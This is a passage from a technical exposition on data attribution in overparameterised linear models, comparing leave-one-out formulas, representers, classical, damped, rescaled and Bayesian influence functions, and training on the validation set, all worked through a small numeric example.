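A push at a late step s is small because the residual has already decayed, and a push at an early step has had a long time to fade. Together, these effects give each term t − 1 shrinking factors. If q is the slowest factor, the length of Δ_t is at most η‖Ψ‖‖y‖ t q^(t−1), which tends to zero as t grows.

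The linearised score of a base example tends to zero as well, in proportion to 1/L. Although candidate D's features also lie in the span of the base features, its score tends to 3 because its residual never vanishes.

The result also holds for large changes in weight. Whatever the positive weights, training with a stable step size stays in the span of the base features and so still ends at θ̂. The weights affect only the route and the speed, as this table of the change in the validation prediction per unit of extra weight shows:

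| Step | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 1.200 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 1.240 |
| 5 | −0.115 | 0.574 |
| 10 | −0.094 | 0.254 |
| 50 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |

Extra weight on example 2 brings the validation prediction towards 3 sooner. Extra weight on example 1 helps for the first few steps and then holds the prediction back, because by then the model over-predicts example 1 and training on it lowers the first parameter. If training stopped at step 5, both examples would matter.

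### Removing an example

The effect of removal follows from the add-one update, with example i as the candidate and the other m − 1 examples as the base set. In the block inversion behind that update, the candidate's coefficient was r/s and its diagonal entry in the inverse Gram matrix was 1/s. Here r is the residual on example i of a model trained without it, and s is its conditional kernel with itself given the other examples. Dividing one by the other gives the left-out residual:

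r = [G⁻¹y]_i / [G⁻¹]_ii.

So one inverse, computed once for the full base set, gives the result of m separate retrainings.

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* derives this formula from ridge regression, where a well-known shortcut computes each left-out residual by dividing the training residual by 1 − h_ii. Here h_ii measures how strongly the prediction on example i depends on its own target. As *Ridge Regularization* (2020) notes, the shortcut appears to break down as the penalty λ goes to zero, and in an interpolating model it becomes 0/0. But λ cancels before we take the limit, because the numerator equals λ[(G + λI)⁻¹y]_i and the denominator equals λ[(G + λI)⁻¹]_ii. For λ = 0.1, the left-out residuals in the small example are about −0.43 and 2.09, and they tend to −0.5 and 2 as λ goes to zero.

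For the parameters, the add-one update gives a shift of r times the part of ψ_i orthogonal to the other base features, divided by s. That last vector lies in the span of the base features, has inner product 1 with ψ_i, and has inner product 0 with every other base feature vector. Only ΨᵀG⁻¹u_i has these properties, so

θ̂ − θ̂₋ᵢ = ([G⁻¹y]_i / [G⁻¹]_ii) ΨᵀG⁻¹u_i,

where θ̂₋ᵢ is the interpolating solution without example i.

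| Removed | Left-out residual | Finished model | Validation prediction | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | (1, 2, 0) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Example 1 | −0.5 | (1.5, 1.5, 0) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Example 2 | 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 4.5 |

Including example i in the training set changes the prediction at any input x by the example's left-out residual times the i-th entry of G⁻¹k(x). For the validation point, G⁻¹k(x) is (0, 1). The validation point has the same features as example 2 except for the free third feature, so fitting example 2 is enough to determine the prediction there.

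Example 1 does make a difference during training. After ten steps, the validation prediction is 2.83 with it and 2.98 without it, and the losses are 0.69 and 0.52 respectively. Training on example 2 alone is faster because no other example's gradient opposes it.

Adding weight to an example and removing it give different measures of its influence because the final model jumps when the weight reaches zero, as it did for a candidate example. The final validation prediction is 3 for any positive weight on example 2, but 1 when the weight is zero. The derivative at weight 1 therefore correctly describes the effect of small changes in weight but gives no information about the effect of removal.

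Removal also misses duplicates, as Pruthi and colleagues point out. If the base set contained example 2 twice, removing either copy would leave the finished model unchanged. (The formula above does not apply, because G then has no inverse.)

### Adding up an example's own updates

In a run that starts from zero, example i's updates add up to [G⁻¹y]_i times its feature vector. The finished prediction at x is therefore a sum with one term per base example:

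ψ(x)ᵀθ̂ = Σ [G⁻¹y]_i k(x_i, x), summed over i.

For the validation point, the terms are −1 × 1 = −1 for example 1 and 2 × 2 = 4 for example 2. If training on one example reverses part of another's effect, the reversal counts towards the first example's share and is not deducted from the other's. Example 1 has a negative share because training on example 2 raises the first two parameters, which makes the prediction on example 1 too high, and training on example 1 then lowers the first parameter.

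The shares do not predict the effect of removing an example, because the coefficients of the remaining examples change. Without example 1, the coefficient of example 2 falls from 2 to 1.5, and its share of the validation prediction falls from 4 to 3. This offsets the loss of example 1's share of −1, so the prediction stays at 3. Without example 2, the coefficient of example 1 changes from −1 to 1, so the prediction falls by 2 rather than 4.

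The two measures of an example's effect on its own prediction at least have the same sign. The share is [G⁻¹y]_i k(x_i, x_i) and the removal effect is [G⁻¹y]_i / [G⁻¹]_ii. The share is never smaller in magnitude, and in the small example it is twice as large for both base examples.

### Representer explanations

Formulas of this kind are studied under the name of representers. In *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) start from properties that an explanation should have. One of them, the efficiency axiom, requires the shares to add up to the prediction. They prove that an explanation satisfies five others exactly when each share is a product α_i K(x_i, x), which is the form of the shares above. Here α_i is a weight for the training example, and K is a kernel measuring its similarity to the test point.

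Tsai and colleagues propose three ways to find the weights. Their tracking representers add up the example's loss derivatives during gradient descent, which in the linear model gives [G⁻¹y]_i. A second version takes less computation because it uses only the derivative at the finished model, but for squared loss and an exact fit that derivative is zero, so every weight would be zero. The third fits a ridge regression to the finished model's predictions and uses its residuals, divided by the product of the number of examples and the penalty, as weights. These weights also tend to [G⁻¹y]_i as the penalty goes to zero.

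The axioms don't determine the kernel, and different kernels can give different shares. The prediction is also a weighted sum of the targets, Σ [G⁻¹k(x)]_i y_i. If we treat each term as a share, the base examples get 0 and 3 instead of −1 and 4. This split satisfies the same axioms, with weights y_i and the kernel k(x)ᵀG⁻²k(x′), so shares that add up correctly are only weak evidence that the split is the right one.

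To test their methods, Tsai and colleagues removed the examples with the most negative shares for a given test point, retrained, and measured how much the model's score on that point rose. They removed up to 10% of the data, and the networks were small convolutional ones for two-class problems. The table gives the average rise, with the same kernel in every column except the last:

| Dataset | Tracking | Derivative at the end | Ridge imitation | Random removal |
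|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.52 | 2.41 | 1.88 | −0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.26 | 2.81 | 2.27 | 0.14 |
| Toxicity | 2.08 | 1.10 | | 0.15 |
| AGnews | 2.56 | 1.88 | | 0.19 |

Summing over training did best on all four datasets. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the gradients become less informative once the loss flattens, and the linear model is the extreme case. The results also show that additive shares can help choose which examples to delete, but the test removed examples in groups, so it gives little evidence about the effect of removing one.

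### Shares of the fall in validation loss

The same accounting works for the validation loss. It is exact under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Let τ be training time, the step size times the number of steps. The parameters then move at the rate Σ r_τ(i)ψ_i, and by the chain rule the validation loss falls at the rate

−dR_val/dτ = (1/m_val) Σ r_τ(i) ⟨r_val,τ, Ψ_val ψ_i⟩, summed over the base examples.

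Each term is the unpropagated contribution of one base example per unit of training time, in the TracIn form. Integrating both sides over all of training shows that the contributions add up exactly to the total fall in validation loss.

In the small example, the loss falls from 8 to 0.5. Example 1 contributes −5/6 to this drop and example 2 contributes 25/3, totalling 7.5. With finite steps of η = 0.2, the contributions are −0.58 and 9.37, totalling 8.79. The excess of 1.29 comes from treating each step's effect on the loss as linear, and it disappears as the steps get smaller.

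The unpropagated contributions add up exactly to the total reduction in loss during training, but they are not estimates of the effect of removing an example. Removing example 2 raises the final loss by 4, less than half of its contribution, and removing example 1 leaves the final loss unchanged.

### Leave-one-out errors during training

Statisticians use left-out residuals mainly to estimate how well a model will predict new data. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes each example in turn, retrains the model, and averages the squared errors on the removed examples. In the small example, this gives (0.25 + 4)/2 = 2.125 for the finished model.

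In *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*, Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024) asked whether the estimate is reliable at every step of training. They compared it with generalised cross-validation, which takes less compute because it needs no retraining. Generalised cross-validation divides the mean squared training error by the square of an average correction, (1 − tr(S)/n)², where S is the matrix that turns the n targets into predictions.

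The main simulation had 3,000 examples, with either 1,500 or 6,000 features drawn from a standard normal distribution. The true parameter vector had norm 5, the noise had standard deviation 1, and the step size was 0.01. With 6,000 features, the leave-one-out estimate stayed close to the true prediction error throughout training, while the generalised estimate deviated greatly from it.

Patil and colleagues prove that the failure is general. Even for normal features and a correct linear model, the generalised estimate converges to the wrong value at almost every training time. When there are more features than examples and training continues, it diverges. The true error stays finite, and tends to r²(1 − n/p) + σ²p/(p − n) by the formulas of Hastie and colleagues, where r is the norm of the true parameter vector and σ² the noise variance. (Patil and colleagues print this limit as r² + σ²,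 which is the error of a model that always predicts zero.)

In the small example, the training residuals after k steps are (I − ηG)^k y, and the shortcut divides the i-th residual by the i-th diagonal entry of (I − ηG)^k. Late in training, the slowest direction dominates both the residuals and the diagonal entries, and the ratios tend to −0.85 and 1.38, whereas the correct left-out residuals are −0.5 and 2. The ridge shortcut is therefore wrong in the limit of long training, even though it is right in the limit of a vanishing penalty and both limits lead to the same θ̂.

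Averaging the corrections makes things worse when there are many directions. Late in training, most directions have decayed, so the average of (I − ηG)^k over all directions is tiny. The mean squared residual is also tiny, but it shrinks less than the square of that average, so the ratio of the mean squared residual to the squared average grows.

Patil and colleagues trace the difference to a trick that works for ridge regression but not for gradient descent stopped at step k. The trick puts the removed example back with its target replaced by the prediction of the model trained without it. That model already fits the altered example perfectly, so adding the example does not change the ridge solution, and the shortcut follows. With gradient descent, the new target is the prediction at step k, so the altered example has a nonzero residual at earlier steps and changes the parameters.

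The remedy is to replace the example's target at every step with the left-out run's current prediction, so that the example contributes nothing to the gradient. Patil and colleagues use this to derive an exact recursive formula for the left-out predictions. When the numbers of examples and features are comparable, computing k steps of the formula takes on the order of n³ + n²k + nk² operations, compared with n³k for retraining. They present the formula to show that exact shortcuts exist, since the matrix decomposition it needs takes too much computation for large problems.

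The paper's positive result is that the leave-one-out estimate converges to the true error uniformly over the steps of training. The theorem requires the true relationship to change at a bounded rate, though it need not be linear, and places conditions on the distributions of features and noise. The left-out residuals can also be used to build prediction intervals. In a simulation with 2,500 examples, 5,000 features and heavy-tailed noise, intervals designed to contain 80% to 95% of new targets generally did so throughout training.

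The theorem assumes that the total step size stays bounded as the problem grows, so it covers early stopping and long but finite training, but not the limit in which the model interpolates.

### Does one example matter much to an interpolating model?

A learning method is stable if removing or replacing one example changes the result only slightly. For an interpolating model, the change in loss on the removed example is its squared left-out residual, because the full model's error there is zero. Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020), in *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution*, bound the average of this quantity and show that the bound is smallest for the minimum-norm interpolating solution. In the linear case, the bound depends on the size of the targets and on the inverse square root of the smallest eigenvalue of G.

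For linear models we can do without a bound. The removal formula gives the distance that the parameters move as

‖θ̂ − θ̂₋ᵢ‖ = |[G⁻¹y]_i| / √([G⁻¹]_ii),

which is 0.71 for example 1 and 2 for example 2. The shift is orthogonal to the model without the example, so it can never be longer than θ̂ itself.

Rangamani and colleagues conclude that the smallest-norm solution has the best test error of all interpolating solutions. This overstates their result, since a smaller upper bound does not imply a smaller error. In their experiment with 200 examples and 1,000 features, the test error rose as they moved away from the smallest-norm solution. But their data had no noise, so the true parameter vector was also an interpolating solution, with a test error of zero. In the small example, (1, 2, 1) fits both the base set and the validation point exactly, but θ̂ does not fit both.

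An interpolating model can also be unstable and still predict well. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) explains how this happens under benign overfitting, where a model fits the noise in its training data exactly and still has a small prediction error. One example may have high leverage in a direction that the training data barely cover. Replacing it changes the model noticeably, but mostly in directions that contribute little to the average prediction error. A large shift in the parameters therefore makes an example influential only if the validation set contains points that the shift affects.

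*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) shows that replacing a training example has at most twice the effect of removing it, since a replacement is one removal and one addition. However, a small effect from replacement does not guarantee a small effect from removal. For example, if a method adds 1 to its output whenever the number of examples is odd, every removal changes whether the 1 is added, but no replacement does. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) studies replacement in deep networks, assuming a training method that finds the exact fit with the smallest weights.

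### How the leave-one-out difference builds up

In *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Yang and Chaudhari (2025) track how removing an example affects the loss on that example throughout training. For each example, they subtract its loss under the full run from its loss under the run without it, then average the differences over all n examples. In the small example, this average ends at 1.0625, which is half the cross-validation error of 2.125 because the loss is half the squared residual. Under certain monotonicity assumptions, the average's expected value lies between the expected generalisation gaps (test loss minus training loss) for n and n − 1 examples.

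They show that the averaged difference D(t) obeys

dD/dt = −c(t) D(t) + ε(t).

The perturbation factor ε(t) is the total variance of the examples' gradients divided by n − 1, and it drives the runs apart. The contraction factor c(t) describes how the shared examples bring the runs back together, much as the powers of H shrink a push in the linear model.

Solving the equation gives D(t) as a quadratic form in the residuals at the start of training, with a matrix that Yang and Chaudhari name the effective Gram matrix. In the interpolating linear model with a zero start, the leave-one-out formula leads directly to a quadratic form with the same final value:

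D(∞) = (1/2n) Σ ([G⁻¹y]_i / [G⁻¹]_ii)².

For more general models, the matrix depends on the whole course of training. c(t) also has D(t) in its denominator, so computing it requires the runs with examples removed. The equation is therefore better for explaining a generalisation gap than for predicting one without retraining.

This explanation fits the experiments well. Yang and Chaudhari trained a network to tell even from odd digits on 2,000 MNIST images, then trained it on the same images with random labels. The generalisation gap was 0.118 with the real labels and 1.372 with the random ones. The initial residual adds little to the gap in the directions belonging to the smallest 5% of the matrix's eigenvalues. Those directions held 87% of the residual's magnitude with the real labels, but only 8% with the random ones.

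The paper also analyses linear regression with normally distributed features. With more features than examples, both factors decay exponentially and the averaged difference stays bounded, unlike the linearised score of a candidate outside the training set. When there are equally many features and examples, the factors decay only as powers of time, and the averaged difference diverges.

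## When does the classical influence function give the long-run answer?

The classical influence function estimates the effect of one training example using only the finished model and the curvature of the loss there. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) traces it to Hampel's 1974 work on robust statistics, and it is still the most widely used method for data attribution. In an overparameterised linear model trained to convergence, it agrees with the linearised score for candidate D, but not for A, B or C.

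### The formula and what it assumes

Let R be the mean base loss and Q its Hessian at the minimum, and give the candidate's loss ℓ_i a weight ε. The parameters that minimise the summed base loss plus εℓ_i satisfy

m∇R(θ) + ε∇ℓ_i(θ) = 0.

Differentiating at ε = 0 shows that the minimiser moves by −(mQ)⁻¹∇ℓ_i per unit of weight. Taking the inner product with the slope of the validation loss gives the classical influence function, with positive values for helpful examples:

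(1/m) ⟨∇R_val, Q⁻¹∇ℓ_i⟩.

For squared loss, mQ = ΨᵀΨ and the formula becomes

(1/m_val) r(i) ⟨r_val, Ψ_val (ΨᵀΨ)⁻¹ψ_i⟩.

The inverse exists only if the base loss curves upwards in every direction at the minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that, contrary to a common belief, the loss need not be convex elsewhere. If there are several minima, the formula describes how the minimum found by training moves. Flat directions are a more serious problem because they leave no single minimiser to follow. When p is greater than m, ΨᵀΨ is a p × p matrix of rank at most m, so it has no inverse.

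### Convergence at a strict minimum

Theorem 2 of Jain and colleagues covers the case without flat directions. It assumes that the loss is twice continuously differentiable, that gradients stay bounded along the run, and that gradient descent converges to a local minimum where Q is positive definite. Under these conditions, S_lin converges to the classical value without further division by L.

The proof follows each push from the candidate through the rest of training. Late in the run, the Hessian is close to Q, and each step on the base set shrinks a displacement to at most ρ times its length, for some ρ < 1. The total effect of pushes before some step L₀ is therefore bounded, so its contribution to the average over L steps vanishes as L grows.

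For later pushes, we can replace the gradients and Hessians by their limits. If each step's matrix is within δ of its limit H_∞ = I − ηmQ, the product of n of them differs from H_∞ⁿ by at most nδρ^(n−1). The sum of nρ^(n−1) over all n is finite, so the total error per push is proportional to δ, and starting from a later L₀ makes δ as small as we like. A push then adds up, over all later steps, to a geometric series:

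η (I + H_∞ + H_∞² + …) = η (I − H_∞)⁻¹ = η (ηmQ)⁻¹ = (1/m) Q⁻¹.

The step size cancels, and averaging over the L pushes gives the classical formula. In a flat direction, a push contributes equally at every later step, so the series has no finite sum and the limit for overparameterised models needs the second division by L.

The theorem omits the condition that the step size must be below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of mQ. With a larger step, a base run that starts exactly at the minimum stays there, but a perturbation from the candidate grows without bound.

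Deleting the third feature from the small example leaves two base examples and two parameters. The Hessian of the summed loss is [[2, 1], [1, 1]], which is positive definite. For D, the inverse Hessian gives a displacement of 3 × (−1, 2) = (−3, 6), which raises the validation prediction by 3. The validation residual is 1, so the classical value is 3. The linearised score of D also tends to 3.

### Candidates in the span of the base features

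D has the same limit in the full model with three features, although the Hessian there is singular. D's feature vector is a combination of base feature vectors, so its pushes never enter a flat direction. For any such candidate we can write ψ_i = Ψᵀc, with c = G⁻¹Ψψ_i. The powers of H shrink Ψᵀc to zero, and the geometric series converges as before. The linearised score tends to

(1/m_val) r(i) ⟨r_val, Ψ_val (ΨᵀΨ)⁺ψ_i⟩,

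where (ΨᵀΨ)⁺ = ΨᵀG⁻²Ψ is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zero ones at zero.

The formula gives the correct limit of the linearised score but greatly overstates the effect of adding D. It predicts that the validation loss will fall by 3, which is impossible because the loss is only 0.5. Adding D actually reduces the loss by 0.5, to zero.

Most of the gap comes from D's own curvature. Including it, as in the exact recursion for the difference between two runs, divides the displacement by 1 + h, where

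h = ψ_iᵀ(ΨᵀΨ)⁺ψ_i

is the candidate's leverage. For D, h = 2, so the displacement shrinks from (−3, 6, 0) to (−1, 2, 0), and the finished model is (0, 4, 0). The validation prediction rises by 1 instead of 3. The slope of the validation loss then gives a reduction of 1, and the quadratic term takes off another half.

For a candidate in the span, h equals the squared length of c. D is the second base example minus the first, so c = (−1, 1) and h = 2. A copy of a base example with a different target has h = 1, and the classical formula gives twice its true displacement. A candidate whose features are the average of 100 base feature vectors has h = 0.01, so the correction hardly matters. The classical formula is therefore most reliable for candidates that resemble many base examples.

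### Candidates outside the span

We can also apply the pseudo-inverse to A, B and C. The result is finite, but it isn't the long-run influence, because the pseudo-inverse discards Pψ_i, the part of the candidate's features that the base set cannot reproduce. The four candidates differ only in that part and in their residuals, so their pseudo-inverse values equal their residuals, which are 1, 2, 3 and 3.

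The predicted displacement is wrong in direction as well as size. For A, it is (−1, 2, 0), which would take the model to (0, 4, 0), where it would no longer fit either base example. But adding A moves the model by (0, 0, 1). The two vectors are orthogonal, as they are for every candidate outside the span, because the pseudo-inverse always gives a combination of base feature vectors and the true shift is a multiple of Pψ_i.

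In an extreme case, a candidate with features (0, 0, 1) and target 1 has a pseudo-inverse value of zero, but adding it corrects the model's third parameter and removes the entire validation loss.

### Damping restores the missing part

In practice people usually add damping to the Hessian, which gives the damped influence

(1/m_val) r(i) ⟨r_val, Ψ_val (ΨᵀΨ + λI)⁻¹ψ_i⟩.

In a direction with curvature σ, the inverse multiplies by 1/(σ + λ). As λ shrinks, this tends to 1/σ where the loss is curved, and equals 1/λ where it is flat. Multiplying the whole expression by λ removes everything except the flat directions:

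λ × damped influence → (1/m_val) r(i) ⟨r_val, Ψ_val Pψ_i⟩ as λ → 0.

The right-hand side is the long-run limit of S_lin/L without the factor η/2. So 1/λ corresponds to ηL/2 in the time average and to ηt in the unaveraged effect at the last step t.

With η = 0.2, a run of 1,000 steps corresponds to λ = 0.01. The table uses the residuals at θ̂ throughout.

| Candidate | Pseudo-inverse | Damped, λ = 0.1 | Damped, λ = 0.01 | S_lin after 1,000 steps | True reduction |
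|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10.84 | 100.98 | 104.10 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 41.68 | 401.96 | 408.41 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 32.52 | 302.94 | 306.32 | −1.5 |
| D | 3 | 2.52 | 2.94 | 3.00 | 0.5 |

The damped values for A, B and C are slightly below S_lin mainly because they use the final residual and so leave out the larger updates early in training.

Ranking candidates by damped influence in an overparameterised linear model, with a small λ chosen only to make the inverse exist, is therefore nearly the same as ranking them by the long-run limit, and it carries over the same errors in ranking and sign. Reducing λ brings the damped Hessian closer to the undamped one but moves the scores of A, B and C further from the truth.

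### Weight decay

Damping can also describe real training with weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step. This is equivalent to adding the ridge penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the summed base loss. The Hessian becomes ΨᵀΨ + λI, which is positive definite, so the argument behind Theorem 2 applies. Pushes in flat directions are now multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step, so they last for roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, and S_lin converges to the damped formula evaluated at the residuals of the ridge solution.

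The limit is finite, but it need not be close to the effect of adding the candidate. The correct displacement is again smaller by a factor of 1 + h, where h = ψ_iᵀ(ΨᵀΨ + λI)⁻¹ψ_i. For a candidate outside the span, h is at least k̃(i,i)/λ, so the classical estimate can be accurate only if the weight decay is much larger than the candidate's conditional kernel with itself. For A, k̃(i,i) = 1:

| Weight decay λ | Validation loss without A | Classical estimate for A | True reduction from adding A |
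|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 15.86 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 5.60 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 5.93 | 1.75 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 7.73 | 0.231 | 0.225 |

The estimate is good only when λ is large enough to make the model poor. With λ = 100, the trained model's validation loss is barely below 8, the loss of an untrained model that predicts zero everywhere.

### Early stopping and decaying step sizes

Stopping after T steps limits the influence of flat directions in much the same way. If the candidate's residual stays constant, its pushes in a direction with curvature σ add up to

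(1 − (1 − ησ)^T) / σ.

As in SOURCE, the early-stopped sum is ηT in a flat direction and about 1/σ where the curvature is high. Damping with λ = 1/(ηT) gives the same values at both extremes. In between, for small step sizes, the early-stopped sum is larger, but never by more than about 30%. In the small example, 50 steps correspond to λ = 0.1. The factor for the flat direction is then 10 with both methods, while for the slower of the two curved directions it is 2.57 with early stopping and 2.07 with damping.

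For the estimate to be accurate, weight decay must be much larger than k̃(i,i). The corresponding condition for early stopping is that ηT k̃(i,i) be much smaller than 1. For A at η = 0.2, this means stopping well before the fifth step. A candidate that the base set almost determines has a small conditional kernel, so its linearised score can stay accurate in its flat part for much longer.

If the step size changes during training, the sum of the step sizes replaces ηT. A schedule that falls linearly from η to zero has a sum of about ηT/2, so the matching damping is 2/(ηT). A schedule of 0.2/s at step s has a sum of only about 1.5 after 1,000 steps, the same as seven or eight steps at a constant 0.2, and the matching damping is 0.67. The damping still tends to zero as training continues under this schedule. If the step sizes shrink fast enough for their sum to converge, the damping stays above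 zero and the base model stops short of the interpolating solution.

### Rescaling by leverage

Rubinstein and Hopkins correct the classical formula for removing a training example by including the leverage h. Removal reduces the curvature, so the classical displacement has to be divided by 1 − h instead of 1 + h. The correction follows from a single Newton step on the loss without the example, which moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to that loss. For squared loss the approximation is exact, so the rescaled formula gives the exact effect of removing one example. The extra computation is small because h uses the same inverse Hessian as the classical formula.

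In an interpolating model, the classical estimate can differ greatly from the actual effect of removing an example. With a ridge penalty of λ = 0.1, removing the second base example lowers the validation prediction by 1.92, but the classical formula gives a drop of only 0.16. The example's leverage is 0.916, and dividing 0.16 by one minus the leverage, 0.084, gives the correct drop up to rounding. As λ tends to zero, the classical estimate tends to 0 and the leverage to 1, but the estimate divided by one minus the leverage tends to 2, which is the leave-one-out effect in the interpolating model.

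The same correction makes the damped formula accurate for candidates. For small λ, the damped change in a prediction is about r(i) k̃(z, x_i)/λ and the leverage is about k̃(i,i)/λ. Dividing the change by the leverage cancels λ and gives the exact add-one update. For A with λ = 0.01, the correction reduces the change in the validation prediction from 100.98 to 0.98, close to the true value of 1. For C it reduces the change from 302.94 to 2.94, and the quadratic term of the validation loss then shows that C does harm.

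Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up the rescaled effects of its members, which leaves out their interactions. Removing both base examples at λ = 0.1 lowers the validation prediction by 2.82. The rescaled effects add up to a drop of 1.88, which is much closer than the classical total of 0.16.

Their tests used logistic regression on fixed representations of images, text and audio, and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The classical formula usually underestimated the effects of removal, while the rescaled one was close to the results of retraining. On a dog-versus-fish classification task with 2,048 features and 1,800 training examples, the classical formula became accurate only under strong regularisation, as we would expect from the linear model.

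The rescaling also explains why classical scores often rank examples well despite being too small. If all the leverages are similar, the classical scores are roughly the true effects times a constant. If the leverages differ, the ranking can fail, and on a cat-versus-dog classification task the classical predictions were in the wrong order.

### Convergence with flat directions and random batches

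Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of the convergence result that covers flat directions and stochastic gradient descent. They show that the derivative of the trained parameters with respect to an example's weight almost surely approaches the pseudo-inverse formula plus a component in the null space of the Hessian. The step sizes must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, which allows 1/s but excludes a constant step size.

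The assumptions rule out candidates such as A because they require the derivative to stay bounded throughout training, and A's derivative does not. They also rule out gradients along the flat directions.

The theorem doesn't determine the null-space component, which can depend on the whole course of training. Suppose A's target were 2, so that the finished base model predicted it exactly. The pseudo-inverse value would be 0, but the linearised score would tend to 3, because A's residuals early in training would have pushed the third parameter's displacement to 3 and nothing would have reversed this. The pseudo-inverse value is correct for the finished model, since θ̂ already fits A and adding A changes nothing.

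Mlodozeniec and colleagues remark that for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, the null-space component is zero throughout training, so the derivative converges exactly to the classical formula. They give no proof, and the remark holds only for examples already in the training set, the kind their paper considers. In the interpolating linear model, the result is exact but not very informative, because the derivative and the classical formula both converge to zero.

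In a test of the theorem with a neural network on the concrete-strength task, the correlation between the derivative's predictions and those of the classical formula rose to about 0.9 as training went on. The correlation was higher for smaller step sizes.

How much the flat directions count can depend on a numerical cut-off. For this task, the code added the weight decay of 0.00001 to the Hessian and treated every eigenvalue below 0.0001 times the largest as zero when inverting it. In the small example, these settings would discard the flat direction and give A a score of about 1. Without the cut-off, A's score would be about 100,001.

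### Attribution to a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues mainly propose treating the result of training as a random draw, because repeated runs on the same data differ in their starting points and batches. They ask how an example changes the distribution of trained models, which can change even if its average doesn't.

The linear model gives a simple example of this. Suppose we draw the starting value of the third parameter from a standard normal distribution. Training on the base set never changes this parameter, so the finished model's validation prediction has mean 3 and variance 1. With A in the training set, every run ends at (1, 2, 1) and predicts 4, so A raises the mean by 1 and reduces the variance to 0.

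Real networks show similar differences between measures. Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained networks after removing different random subsets of the data, then ranked the subsets by how much their removal changed the predictions. The top 10% by change in mean and the top 10% by change in variance shared only 8% of their members on the concrete task and 11% on MNIST.

A second theorem in the paper replaces training with a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a parameter vector falls exponentially with its loss. At low temperature the distribution concentrates on the minima, and the classical formula gives the best small shift for turning the old distribution into the new one. The proof assumes that the example's loss is the same at every minimum. In an interpolating model, base examples meet this condition because their loss is zero at every exact fit, but A does not because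 its loss depends on the third parameter. Any positive weight on A, however small, makes the distribution concentrate at (1, 2, 1), and no small shift can reproduce that change.

### Bayesian influence functions

Sampling from a distribution over parameters also avoids inverting the Hessian. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, sample parameters near the trained model and measure the covariance between the loss on a training example and the loss on a validation example. They add a penalty (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² to the training loss to keep the samples nearby. Up to sign, the covariance is the derivative of the expected validation loss with respect to the training example's weight.

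They show that the first term in an expansion of this covariance is the damped influence function, with γ as the damping constant. For the linear model with squared loss and one validation point z, the expansion has only two terms:

r(i) r_val k_γ + ½ k_γ², where k_γ = ψ(z)ᵀ(ΨᵀΨ + γI)⁻¹ψ_i.

The second term is never negative, and it raises the score of a candidate that reduces the uncertainty at the validation point, even if the model already predicts that candidate correctly. In a flat direction it grows like 1/γ², faster than the damped influence function, which grows like 1/γ. For A, the two terms are equal when γ is about 0.66. At γ = 0.01 the first term is 101 and the second is about 5,100, so for small γ the Bayesian score of such a candidate mostly measures uncertainty. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to choose γ, which is part of the score's definition.

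In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they retrained a network with two million parameters on random subsets of the data. Their Bayesian method predicted the losses about as well as EK-FAC, a standard layer-by-layer approximation to the inverse Hessian, but EK-FAC was about five times as fast at this size. When they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, the average rank correlation with the results of retraining was 0.110 for the Bayesian method, 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for plain inner products of gradients, which ignore curvature. The standard deviations were between 0.11 and 0.13, so EK-FAC's small lead over the inner products is not evidence that its curvature correction helped in this test.

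## Can one run on the validation set replace a run for every example?

All the influence scores so far require a second training run, a recursion, or at least a gradient for each candidate. With tens of thousands of candidates, even one gradient each is a lot of computation. But there is only one validation set, so Jain and colleagues train on that instead and check which candidates the model then predicts better.

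### The symmetry behind the swap

Take one gradient step of size η on an example x. To first order, the loss on another example z falls by

η ⟨∇ℓ(θ, z), ∇ℓ(θ, x)⟩.

The influence is symmetric in x and z, so a step on z lowers the loss on x by as much as a step on x lowers the loss on z. Likewise, one step on the mean validation loss lowers a candidate's loss by as much as one step on the candidate lowers the mean validation loss.

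For squared loss we can also write down the part that is not symmetric. With residuals r_x and r_z and ordinary kernel k, a step on x lowers the loss on z by exactly

η r_x r_z k − ½ η² r_x² k²,

and a step on z lowers the loss on x by the same expression with r_z² in place of r_x². The two agree only if the residuals have the same size or k is zero.

Starting from θ̂ in the small example, a step on A lowers the validation loss by 0.32, and a step on the validation point lowers A's loss by the same amount. For C, the first-order value is 1.2 in both directions, but the exact values differ. A step on C moves the validation prediction past its target, to 4.2, and lowers the validation loss by only 0.48. A step on the validation point lowers C's loss by 1.12, because the prediction for C is still far from its inflated target.

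Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) had already proposed the same swap in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*. They point out that the classical influence function is symmetric too, because the Hessian is symmetric. In practice, the swap saves computation because each candidate needs only a forward pass, which computes the model's output and loss but no gradient. On one image model, they found that computing a gradient took up to 10.92 times as long as a forward pass.

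### Interleaved and Parallel ToV

Jain and colleagues turn the symmetry into two algorithms. Both start by drawing a random base set from the pool. Interleaved ToV then repeats these steps for L epochs (passes through the data):

1. Train the base model on the base set for one epoch, continuing from the previous epoch.
2. Copy the model and train the copy on the validation set for one epoch, with the learning rate multiplied by a small factor ε.
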